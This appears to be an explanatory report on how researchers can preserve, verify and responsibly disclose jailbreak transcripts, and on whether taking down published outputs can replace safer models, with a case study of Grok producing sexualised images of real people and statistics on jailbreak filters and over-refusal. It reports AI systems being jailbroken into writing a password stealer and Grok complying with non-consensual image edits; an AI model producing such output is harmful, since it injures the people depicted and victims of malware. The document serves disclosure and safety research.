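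A transcript good enough to convince a sceptic can also help an attacker. On Anthropic's proposed severity scale, a technique scores higher if it is already widely available online, so publishing one raises its score. The author can't reverse this by deleting the link, because archives and datasets may already have copies.

Readers need the answer to judge whether it is harmful and the input to test how often the jailbreak works, but the two carry different risks. If the jailbreak only gets the model to insult a politician, the author can usually publish both. If it gets the model to write a password stealer, the answer is dangerous to anyone whose computer it reaches, and others could use the input to produce new versions.

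For a case like that, the researcher could publish the model, the date, the number of tries and successes, and a description of what the program does. She could also show the full transcript to an independent expert, who would confirm the result under their own name. Her readers would have to trust the expert, which is less satisfying than checking for themselves but much better than trusting a screenshot.

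She could also wait to publish the input until OpenAI has fixed the flaw. That would be safer, though the input might still work on another company's model. But her readers could no longer confirm the claim by trying the input on ChatGPT. They would need a record from before the fix, and the best one would be the shared page that OpenAI had disabled.

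## Preserving and reporting a jailbreak transcript

The researcher with the password stealer should make that record herself before she publishes or reports anything, while the page still loads and the input still works.

### Making the record

She can do most of the work in an afternoon with free tools:

1. She films her screen while she reloads the shared page and scrolls from the first message to the last. She also writes down the model, the date and time, her custom instructions and memory settings, any attached files, and how many tries failed.
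2. She saves the page and asks ChatGPT for an export of her data. She never edits these files. If she wants to black something out, she does it in a copy.
3. She computes a cryptographic hash of each file.
4. She sends the hashes to a timestamping service, which signs them together with the current time.
5. She asks someone she doesn't work with to run the same input in new chats on their own account and note every result.

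The witness should type the prompts when the jailbreak is rerun. If they only watch over a video call, the person reporting the jailbreak could show them a page altered in the browser. The rerun also puts the witness's account at risk, so the person reporting the jailbreak should warn them.

She should leave the original chat in her account. Deleting it would start the 30-day countdown to the deletion of OpenAI's copy, which may be the only evidence that can settle a dispute. A developer who reached the model through the API should also save the identifier returned with each answer, because OpenAI can use it to look for the request in its logs.

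None of this applies if the model produced sexual images of children. In most countries, saving or passing on such images is a crime even for someone who means to expose a flaw, so anyone who encounters them should report them and keep no copy.

### What a hash shows

SHA-256, the usual choice of hash function, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit code, normally written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in the transcript produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same code. The researcher can therefore post the code on her blog today and keep the transcript private. If she shows someone the file in six months, they can compute the code again, and a match means she hasn't changed the file since posting the code.

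The timestamping service receives only the hash, so it never sees the transcript. Its signed timestamp shows that the file existed by that time, but not how much earlier she made it.

Neither a hash nor a timestamp shows that ChatGPT wrote anything. A forger can type an imaginary conversation, hash it and have it timestamped, and every check will succeed. But a timestamp limits what a forger could have known. Suppose OpenAI announces on 10 March that it has fixed an unusual flaw, and the researcher has a transcript timestamped 1 March that demonstrates the same flaw. Most people would find it hard to believe she made that up. She could have cheated by timestamping a hundred guesses and revealing only the right one, so it helps if she posts each hash publicly, under her name, when she makes it.

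She may later want to show a reviewer her input but not the program, so she can hash each message separately and then hash the list of codes. Someone could still work out a short message from its code by hashing every possibility. If a message contains only a ten-digit phone number, there are 10 billion possibilities, and a computer that tries 10 million a second will find the right one in under 17 minutes. She can prevent this by adding a different long random string to each message before hashing it and keeping that string secret until she reveals the message.

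### Proving that the text came from ChatGPT

An ordinary secure connection leaves no proof of what a website sent. The browser and the server use the same secret keys to encrypt and check their messages, so the researcher could use those keys to fabricate a convincing record afterwards.

TLSNotary, an open-source protocol, solves this by bringing in another party, called a notary:

1. The researcher's computer and the notary jointly open a connection to chatgpt.com. Each holds only part of the keys, and OpenAI's server treats them as one ordinary visitor.
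2. The server sends the page. The researcher has to commit to the data she received before she could have altered it.
3. The notary signs a statement about the session without reading the page.
4. The researcher can now reveal all or part of the page, and anyone can check it against the notary's statement.

Readers have to trust that she and the notary didn't collude, because together they hold all the keys. A university or a newspaper would make a better notary than a friend.

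The share page is probably the easiest version to notarise, since she can reload it until OpenAI disables it. She would then have lasting evidence that chatgpt.com displayed this text on this date. Saving the page in the Wayback Machine gives similar evidence with less effort, but it also publishes the password stealer. Neither method recovers what a share page leaves out, such as custom instructions, or rules out that she got ChatGPT to repeat text she had written.

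OpenAI could make all this much simpler by signing transcripts. It would attach a digital signature covering the input, the answer, the model version, the time and any hidden settings, and anyone could check it with a key that OpenAI publishes. In a dispute about a jailbreak, this would be unusually convincing evidence, because a company has no motive to sign a fake that embarrasses it. But users would lose deniability. If someone leaked the job-seeker's signed chat, for example, she couldn't claim it was a forgery. OpenAI could mostly avoid this by signing a chat only when the user asks.

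No major chatbot company seems to offer signed transcripts for ordinary chats. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), users currently can't check that an answer came from the model the developer names. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap for AI models run as cloud services.

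Even with a signature, readers would have to take the company's word for which model answered. In November 2026, Anthropic and outside collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype that mathematically proves that a particular model generated a particular reply. A tester could use such a proof to check whether Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.8 had answered.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that anyone can download. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) takes up 18.78 megabytes, and a reader's computer needs about 20 seconds to check it. Producing proofs takes about 72 times as much computing per chip as running the model, and about 94 times under the heaviest load. That is a big improvement on the methods described in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap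 Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), which were thousands of times slower than normal use.

No company will prove every chat at 72 times the cost. But the prototype runs at about 110 tokens a second, so a company that had kept the exact input and settings could prove a disputed answer of about 1,000 tokens on request in about nine seconds. Anthropic hasn't announced such a service for Claude, and it doesn't promise that the prototype's code matches the formally checked design in every detail.

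### Where to take the evidence

The researcher has five main ways to report what she found.

| Channel | Who can check the claim | What she may publish | What happens to her account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public post | Anyone, while the link and the flaw last | Whatever she likes, within the law | The company may warn or ban her |
| Private report | The company | Depends on its terms; she may have to wait for a fix | No protection unless the terms promise it |
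| Bug bounty | The company | Often nothing without its permission | Testing within the rules is allowed |
| Shared flaw database | Its editors and, for open entries, its readers | Usually a summary without dangerous details | No protection |
| Government institute | Its staff | Anything she hasn't agreed to keep confidential | No protection |

Only the company controls her account, so a database or an institute can't shield her from a ban, however seriously it takes her report.

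Private reporting is well organised for ordinary security flaws. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers, the standard identifiers in the best-known public list of software vulnerabilities, to some flaws that outsiders find in its software. It aims to acknowledge a report within three business days, asks the reporter to keep the flaw confidential while it works on a fix, and then agrees a disclosure timeline with them. But OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from this scheme and refers people who find them to other channels, so the CVE list will normally have no entry for a jailbreak. Specialised collections such as the AI Incident Database may accept one, but OpenAI has no duty to respond to an entry there.

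Someone reporting a jailbreak should read the terms of any form before submitting it. On its page for reporting security incidents, OpenAI requires people to share information "unconditionally". Anyone who wants a say in the publication date should probably agree on one before submitting the report.

Bounties reward only certain jailbreaks. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* quotes OpenAI as saying that its general safety bounty doesn't cover jailbreaks, though the terms in OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* are slightly less strict. OpenAI won't pay for a jailbreak that makes the model rude or gets it to repeat what a search engine would find, but it may consider a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix. The password stealer might qualify, especially if a single missing filter explains it.

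OpenAI pays much more for biology. Under OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), accepted applicants had to find a single prompt that, in a clean chat, got the model to answer five dangerous questions without triggering moderation. The first to succeed would get $25,000. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* later doubled the reward and turned the contest into a permanent private programme, which now covers GPT-5.6 and later models. The clear definition of success makes claims easier to judge, but the public doesn't see the attempts. OpenAI's biology bounties in 2025 put prompts, answers and findings under a non-disclosure agreement.

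A government institute can employ specialists to judge an answer that nobody should publish. It can test a released model without permission, but its access to unreleased models depends on the company. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model and had worked with the British and American government institutes as well as private testers (*Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025). Anthropic, however, declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026).

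Reporting to a government can also have much larger consequences than the researcher intends, such as the export controls on Fable 5.

### Bans and safe harbours

For researchers, a safe harbour is a company's promise not to punish good-faith testing. It is separate from the safe harbour that protects hosts from liability. A legal safe harbour rules out lawsuits, and a technical one rules out account bans. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers need both.

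A ban is a more likely punishment than a lawsuit. In the winter of 2023–24, the artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of film stills. Midjourney banned him, and when he opened new accounts to continue, it banned those too. Schwinn and colleagues also had accounts suspended. Nobody needed to sue to stop the work in either case.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published promises not to take legal action over security research that follows their rules. They wrote these promises mainly for software flaws, so someone who jailbreaks a model may not be covered and could lose her account.

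Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) proposed a broader system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Researchers would fill in a standard report with the model version, the time, a session identifier, the rule the output broke, and estimates of how severe and how common the flaw is. Companies would accept reports of all kinds of flaws, including jailbreaks, and give good-faith reporters a safe harbour. A coordination centre would pass each report to every company the flaw might affect, because an input that works on one model often works on others. Currently, the researcher could report her input to OpenAI and never learn that it also works on Gemini.

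The standard report would make a false claim riskier, since OpenAI could look up the session identifier, but it wouldn't prevent forgery. Deciding who counts as acting in good faith is harder. A criminal could test password stealers all week and file one report as cover. A company could reasonably limit the protection to people who register beforehand, test only from a named account and don't use the output against anyone.

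Some evaluators have started to press AI companies to protect researchers. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026. Under the policy, it normally warns a developer about a serious security flaw first and generally goes public within 60 days. It may skip the warning if the developer has a pattern of retaliating against researchers or offers them no reasonable safe harbour. A developer that gets no warning learns about the flaw when everyone else does, which gives companies a practical reason to promise protection.

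Transluce treats a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of request, as a security flaw. It decides case by case whether to warn the developer about most other bad behaviour, such as flattery or hate speech. This distinction makes sense because a 60-day delay helps if a company can fix a flaw that criminals would exploit, but keeping quiet about a chatbot that manipulates teenagers mostly leaves parents uninformed. Transluce may also withhold some of its attack inputs from the developer, so that it can later test whether the company fixed the problem or only blocked the examples it had seen.

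### Access to the company's own records

All of these channels start with a jailbreak that an outsider produced. Only someone with access to OpenAI's internal data can find out how often jailbreaks succeed or how many harmful pages the company has already removed.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request non-public data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content. They apply to the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base, which for OpenAI is Ireland. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The company can object that sharing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, and the regulator then decides.

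Once ChatGPT's extra obligations begin in January 2027, a university team could ask for a sample of disabled share links and work out how many contained usable malware. A blogger working alone wouldn't qualify, and a single disputed screenshot probably isn't a systemic risk. OpenAI could also argue that the right to request data covers only ChatGPT's search function, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 estimate that ChatGPT searched the web for 46% of queries. If OpenAI's argument succeeded, researchers might not be able to get data on the rest, which could include jailbreaks because they don't require a web search.

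Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company, can see far more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments.

Three weeks later, METR published its first big report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the report, Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know where evidence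 is missing, though they still can't check the conclusions themselves.

On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own training or oversight. Apollo has the right to explain publicly the limits it worked under.

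Transluce's agreement with OpenAI is the most relevant to transcripts. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests, including many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from its report, and Transluce is not allowed to publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, and Transluce will disclose which access requests OpenAI turned down.

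Critics think this falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but agrees that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Transluce itself rejects the term "employee-like" for its access.

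Some delay before publication is easier to defend. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a working jailbreak, but much less so for a finding that OpenAI's tests are poor, because no attacker could use that finding.

The researcher could borrow two ideas from these evaluators' agreements by telling the public what is missing and giving the full version to people who can judge it. None of the evaluators is responsible for settling a blogger's claim about ChatGPT, though, and their projects concern the models' training and testing more than individual chats.

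### A workable compromise

She could publish a redacted notice, post a hash of the full transcript and leave a sealed copy with named reviewers.

| Evidence | Public notice | Sealed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Model, date, settings, successes and failures | Included | Included |
| The input | Added once the company has fixed the flaw | Included |
| The password stealer | Described in a sentence or two | Included |
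| Other people's personal details | Left out | Left out unless a reviewer needs them |
| Hash and timestamp | Included | Reviewers check the file against them |

She can seal the copy by encrypting it and splitting the key among three reviewers, so that any two can open the file together but none can do so alone. She might choose one reviewer, OpenAI another, and those two could agree on the third, perhaps someone from a university or a nonprofit evaluator. This makes it harder for either side to pack the panel, and one careless reviewer can't leak the program.

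The reviewers would check that the file matches the published hash and that her summary describes it fairly. They could run the program on an isolated computer and try the input in new chats. They would also ask OpenAI to compare the transcript with its record of the conversation. She can authorise this because it is her chat. OpenAI's confirmation would be evidence that ChatGPT wrote the text, which the hash can't provide. If OpenAI denied this, a notarised copy of the share page would show whether the denial was true.

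A deadline would keep the company from delaying indefinitely, as a researcher accused Anthropic of doing in December 2026. Transluce's 60 days seem a sensible default. If the input still works after that, she shouldn't necessarily publish it, because the people whose passwords it could help steal aren't responsible for OpenAI's delay. The reviewers could instead announce that the flaw is still unfixed, which would embarrass the company without giving attackers the input.

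All this takes skilled people's time, and nobody is currently required to provide it. The effort would be excessive for a nearly harmless jailbreak, but it is probably worthwhile for a working password stealer, even if OpenAI refuses to take part. Two reviewers could still open the file, test the program and sign their findings.

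## Can moderation of published outputs replace a safer model?

Once OpenAI disables the researcher's page, new readers can't get the password stealer there, but the input that produced it may still work. A company could in principle take down such pages without repairing the model, and act on harmful output only after it becomes public.

### What each measure can reach

Published outputs can harm the person who shared them, the people who read them, the people they are about, and anyone a reader later attacks using a jailbreak copied from those outputs.

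| Harm | Safer model | Generation-time filter | Moderation after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users expose their own private details | No effect, because the model was right to help | No effect | Removes the page once somebody notices it |
| A page deceives its readers | Helps if the model wrote the page, much less if the attacker supplied the text | Much the same | Protects everyone who hasn't opened it yet |
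| A page harms someone named or shown on it | Can prevent a fake nude but can't tell whether an accusation is true | Much the same, but can also check the finished image | Works once someone finds the page |
| Readers reuse a published jailbreak | A repair makes every copy of the method useless | Can block the method even for people who saved it | Keeps the method from new readers only |

A safer model wouldn't have protected the job-seeker who shared her CV or stopped the criminals who supplied their own text for fake download pages. In these cases the company needs moderation and better sharing features, no matter how good its model is.

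When someone publishes a jailbreak, fixing the model or its filter matters more than removing the post, because only a fix stops saved copies of the method from working.

The table leaves out harmful answers that nobody publishes. If someone gets working instructions for a poison and doesn't publish them, there is no page to scan, report or take down. The effect of moderation therefore depends on how many harmful answers become public and how many people read them.

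### Ten thousand harmful answers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot gives harmful answers to 10,000 people in a month and they share 2% of the answers, creating 200 public pages. If the company took down all 200 pages the moment they appeared, it would protect every potential reader, but the 10,000 people would still have the answers they asked for. If it instead made the model fail half as often, 5,000 of those people would get no harmful answer and 100 of the pages would never exist, but the other 100 would stay up.

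To compare the two, let N be the number of harmful answers, s the share rate and v the number of views each page would get. N people then see a harmful answer in their own chat, and N × s × v see one on a public page. Cutting the model's failures by a fraction f prevents N × f × (1 + s × v) of these exposures. A takedown that comes early enough to stop a fraction d of the views prevents N × s × v × d. If d is larger than f, takedown prevents more when

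s × v > f ÷ (d − f)

For an instant takedown (d = 1) and a model that fails half as often (f = 0.5), the right-hand side is 1. At a share rate of 2%, the two sides are equal at 50 views per page.

| Share rate | Views per page | Exposures prevented by instant takedown | Exposures prevented by halving failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 | 5,500 |
| 2% | 10 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 2% | 50 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
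| 2% | 1,000 | 200,000 | 105,000 |
| 100% | 10 | 100,000 | 55,000 |

Takedown works best when a few pages reach a large audience. But takedowns take time, and if half the views come before the page is removed, halving the model's failures prevents more exposures than takedown does, however often users share conversations.

The formula also counts every exposure as equally bad. The person who requests a phishing page is the criminal and only its readers are victims, so takedown deserves more weight than the table gives it. But someone who deliberately extracts instructions for making a weapon is probably more dangerous than a curious reader, which favours the safer model.

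Halving the failures also takes more than halving a jailbreak's success rate, because people try again. If a jailbreak works on 20% of tries, someone who makes ten attempts has an 89% chance of at least one success. Cutting the rate to 10% lowers that chance only to 65%.

### Grok on X: publishing without a share button

The last row of the table, with a share rate of 100%, describes Grok on X. From late December 2025, anyone on X could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok's account posted the result in the same thread. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) contrasts this process, which took a single public message, with the older way of making a fake nude, in which the abuser had to find a tool, obtain a photo, generate the picture in private and then post it somewhere.

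Image requests to Grok rose sharply after Elon Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini on 31 December. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports that Grok's account posted over 4.4 million images from then until 8 January, up from 311,762 in the preceding nine days. The reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

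The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) gives a higher estimate. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 8 January, and classed 65% as sexualised. That comes to about three million images, including an estimated 23,000 of children. The figure for children is based on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

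Neither estimate shows how many of the images were non-consensual. CCDH didn't look at the prompts or the original photos, and its definition included ordinary swimwear, so it would have counted a picture of a woman in a swimsuit even if she had requested it herself.

### Limits on what Grok could make

X and xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers on 9 January, though the separate Grok app stayed free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X also said it would block users from generating such images "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to the German broadcaster DW.

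*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, provides the best before-and-after measurement. Of 20,000 images that Grok posted on X around the turn of the year, 53% showed people in minimal attire. By 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10%. The total number of images had also fallen sharply after the paywall, so the number of sexualised images must have fallen by more than these percentages suggest.

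It isn't clear which measure caused the fall. The fall came before or just as X announced its block on revealing clothing, so xAI may have already tightened Grok's restrictions without announcing it. The paywall had also changed who was requesting images. Verified users made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards.

The limits had obvious gaps. In late January, Conger and colleagues reported that Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits didn't apply to Grok's own app and website, where people could make much more explicit pictures.

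Nine reporters then tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) and told it that the people in the photos hadn't consented. According to Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in a second round five days later. With so few prompts, the fall from 82% to 67% could plausibly be chance. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same requests.

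### How often it still happened

Fontana and colleagues provide the most thorough evidence on what Grok did in public after these limits were introduced. From 19 February to 27 March 2026, they used ten research accounts to check Grok's replies at random times and collected about two million conversations, including 51,477 in which Grok had made an image. They had first asked X for official access to its data, which EU law lets researchers request, but X declined.

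The researchers could still retrieve the pictures for 50,041 conversations. A model that reads both text and images flagged 2,643 in which Grok seemed to have produced an intimate image of a real person at a user's request. One of the researchers reviewed all of these and confirmed 1,526, or about 3% of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed cases the user claimed to be the person in the picture, so those images may have been consensual.

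The true share could be higher. The researchers checked for missed cases in 100 of the roughly 47,400 conversations that the model didn't flag. A single miss in that sample would suggest about 470 across all the unflagged conversations.

CCDH's 65% and the 3% here don't show a fall, because they measure different things. CCDH counted every sexualised picture, while Fontana and colleagues counted only those where the user had explicitly asked for a sexualised picture. All their data come from after the January limits, so they can't show whether the limits reduced the problem. They do show that Grok kept making these images throughout the five weeks for users, most of whom were probably paying for the service.

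The requests help to explain why. In 60% of the confirmed cases, users asked for more revealing clothes, and in 42% they asked Grok to remove clothes or show more skin. (A conversation could fall into both groups.) Others asked for a new pose, a wet look or a costume copied from a second photo. "Make the dress transparent" is harmless if the image is a drawing of a mannequin, so a filter has to look at the photo, the request and the result together to recognise the abuse.

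### What X removed afterwards

There is much less evidence on removal. On 15 January, CCDH checked the 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, between one and two and a half weeks after Grok had posted them. Twenty-nine were still publicly accessible in posts, according to the Scottish magazine Holyrood, although these should have been among the easiest moderation decisions. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that images could still be opened at their direct addresses after the posts were gone.

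Fontana and colleagues didn't measure removal, but their figures put a rough upper limit on it. The media from 1,436 conversations had disappeared by the time their model tried to fetch them, and they couldn't tell whether users or X had deleted them. If X had deleted every one because it was an intimate image, which is a very generous assumption, it would have removed 1,436 and left at least 1,526 on its servers, more than half of the intimate images in the sample. Some of the posts that showed the remaining images may no longer be up, given what CCDH found about direct addresses.

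X's reporting system had failed a test before Grok made the problem worse. In a 2024 audit cited by Fontana and colleagues, Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues reported images on X as non-consensual nudity, and X removed none of them within three weeks. When they reported images for copyright infringement, X removed them promptly. The audit predates the American 48-hour rule for intimate images, so X may be faster now. According to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*, Britain's regulator, Ofcom, found in October 2026 that X was reviewing reports of hate and terrorism more quickly, but Ofcom still had concerns about how well X takes down illegal content.

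Limits on Grok don't stop people from uploading pictures from elsewhere. PCWPlus' *Bármit is mond Elon Musk, az X-re átnevezett Twitteren még mindig vannak* (September 2026, in Hungarian) reports that X had by then tightened its limits on Grok but still hosted child abuse material posted by users. X therefore needs an effective way to remove this material even if Grok never makes another such image.

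Suspending accounts differs from removal and limits on Grok because it stops the user. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and nine of them accounted for a fifth of the total. If X had suspended every account immediately after its first confirmed case, it would have prevented all but each user's first case. That would have been 687 fewer cases, or 45%, provided nobody came back with a new account.

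Some legal pressure now targets the tools themselves. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December 2026, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule or only had to enforce its existing ones. In November, two American states sued Musk's companies, arguing that choices made in building Grok led to the flood of sexualised images, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026).

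According to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), X said that people who tried to make sexual images of minors had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" and that it had acted promptly. That defence is weak for the wider flood of images. AI Forensics found that simple requests were enough in December. A post from Grok's account acknowledged sexualised images of two young girls on 28 December, and the first limit came 12 days later.

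### What a filter can catch, and at what price

The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* argues that even basic safeguards help, because ChatGPT filters unsafe prompts before it makes a picture and people have abused it far less visibly than Grok. Safeguards probably do help, but the comparison is biased in ChatGPT's favour. Its pictures stay private unless someone publishes them, so outsiders would see less of the abuse even if there were just as much.

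The Grok study gives a rough idea of the drawbacks of a filter on X. If X had used the researchers' model to hold back every image the model flagged, it would have stopped all 1,526 confirmed cases, along with 1,117 conversations that the human reviewer considered acceptable, or 2.3% of the acceptable ones. X would also have had to run a large model on every image. Many companies would find that error rate too high for ordinary requests, but it seems tolerable for edits to photos of real people, and a second check could reduce it.

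The best-known results for text come from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested filters that read both the user's request and the answer as Claude writes it. In a test of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts, aimed mainly at information about chemical, biological and similar weapons, the filters reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing.

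Wrongful refusals and computing requirements have since fallen. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, describes a system in which a check that needs little computing screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more demanding check. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic and used about a fortieth of the computing needed by a simpler design that ran the more demanding check on every exchange. On 100 million harmless requests, a rate of 0.38% would mean 380,000 wrongful refusals, and a rate of 0.05% would mean 50,000. The filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June 2026 blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique that Amazon had reported.

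These are strong results, but a filter that stops 99% of a million harmful requests still lets 10,000 answers through, as many as in the worked example. A filter also works well only on the kinds of content its makers trained it to detect, so one built for weapons won't block a fake invoice. And a filter that Anthropic installs in June doesn't remove a page someone published in May.

Moderators therefore still have to review old pages, answers that filters miss, and text that is harmless until someone publishes it. Filters will block most of the crude cases, so moderators will have fewer to review, but the remaining ones will be more unusual and take longer to judge.

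### Models that nobody hosts

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run them. A person who does this at home has no share button or company filter. The developer can train the model to refuse some requests before releasing it, but users can undo that training, and the developer can't recall the copies.

No AI company then hosts the output, so none can take it down. If the user posts it on Reddit or X, that site can remove the post, just as it could remove a screenshot. If the user sends it to a private group, probably nobody will remove it.

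Fontana and colleagues cite Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, who found many downloadable models for making pictures of real people without their consent on sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai. Those sites can delete a model's page, which makes the model harder to find, but people who already have it can still use it. Fontana and colleagues also cite a study which found that new US regulation didn't suppress activity on three forums where people make such images.

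This is a reason to take care before releasing a model's weights, but it does little to justify neglecting safety in hosted models, because running a capable model at home still takes more effort than typing a reply on X.

### Does takedown hide failures?

People who favour quick removal point out that it limits the spread of harmful material and gives developers time to fix the problem. If the researcher's page comes down within an hour, fewer thieves learn the input while OpenAI works on a fix. The case for removing a fake nude is even stronger, because the woman in it gains nothing from leaving it up as evidence.

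But time helps only if the company uses it to fix the model. Critics worry that removing an embarrassing page also removes much of the company's reason to spend money on the model. Removal can then become a cheap substitute for repair, and a company that is very good at it could look safe to outsiders while its model fails as often as before.

Grok's case offers some support for this worry. By late January, X and xAI had restricted Grok's public account, whose images anyone could count, but not the app and website, where people generated sexual images in private. If the companies had acted only out of concern for the people in the pictures, it would be hard to explain why they gave less attention to the more explicit service.

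However, the companies may have responded more to the law than to publicity. AI Forensics notes that the EU's platform rules applied to X but not to Grok's separate app and website. The effects of law and publicity are also hard to separate, because regulators in several countries opened investigations after the images had caused a public outcry.

Even if publicity did force the change, it was a terrible way to get it, because researchers could measure the problem only thanks to the millions of sexualised images Grok had put in front of the public. A company can remove such images and still keep itself under pressure by publishing how many harmful outputs it removed, what kind they were and how many came from its own model. Outsiders would need a way to check those numbers. X refused Fontana and colleagues the access that would have let them make such checks with its cooperation.

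Developers can also learn from failures that users publish. A shared jailbreak contains the exact wording that worked, which is useful for training a filter. Some people who post jailbreaks for fun would never fill in a report form. But the page doesn't need to stay public, because the developer can save a copy and disable the link right away. Amazon's report on Fable 5 led to a new filter even though the public never saw the transcript.

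Once OpenAI takes down a page, other developers such as Google can't test the inputs it contained on their own models. OpenAI could solve this problem by sharing dangerous transcripts with its competitors privately, so this problem isn't a good reason to leave them public.

The worry that takedowns hide a model's failures seems a better argument for disclosing those failures than for leaving the pages up. It is strongest for mild failures, such as a chatbot insulting a politician, because the page does little damage and readers learn something true about the model.

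### A way to find out

The share of removed jailbreak transcripts that still work later would help to settle whether moderation can replace a safer model. Suppose a company takes down 200 pages in January, each containing an input that had worked. In April it runs every input again in 59 new chats, which gives a 95% chance of detecting an input that still works at least 5% of the time. If 10 of the 200 inputs (5%) still get a harmful answer, the company has probably used the time since January to fix the model. If 150 (75%) do, it has mostly removed pages while the model stayed vulnerable.

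The figure would be much more informative alongside the same figure for pages that stayed public. If 40% of the removed jailbreaks still worked in April but only 10% of the public ones did, that would suggest publicity speeds up repairs. The company would have to compare jailbreaks of similar severity, since it presumably removes the worst ones first and may also repair those first. It would also need to test slightly reworded inputs, because a filter that recognises only the original wording would make a jailbreak look repaired when it still works.

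No company or outside group seems to have published this figure, and the nearest evidence is only loosely related. The two rounds of the Reuters test were five days apart and didn't involve removed pages. Anthropic's figure of over 99% covers a single technique that had attracted the US government's attention, so it is weak evidence of what happens to an ordinary jailbreak. A researcher complained in December 2026 that Anthropic had ignored his working jailbreak, but that is one case.

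An AI company could produce the figure in a few days, because it has the removed transcripts, the model and a record of who removed each page. An outside team could attempt a rougher version with the jailbreaks in the *sharetrawl* dataset. It could check which of the original links are dead, then run the inputs from both the dead and the live links on the current models. But a dead link doesn't show who removed the page, so the result would mix the company's takedowns with chats that users deleted.
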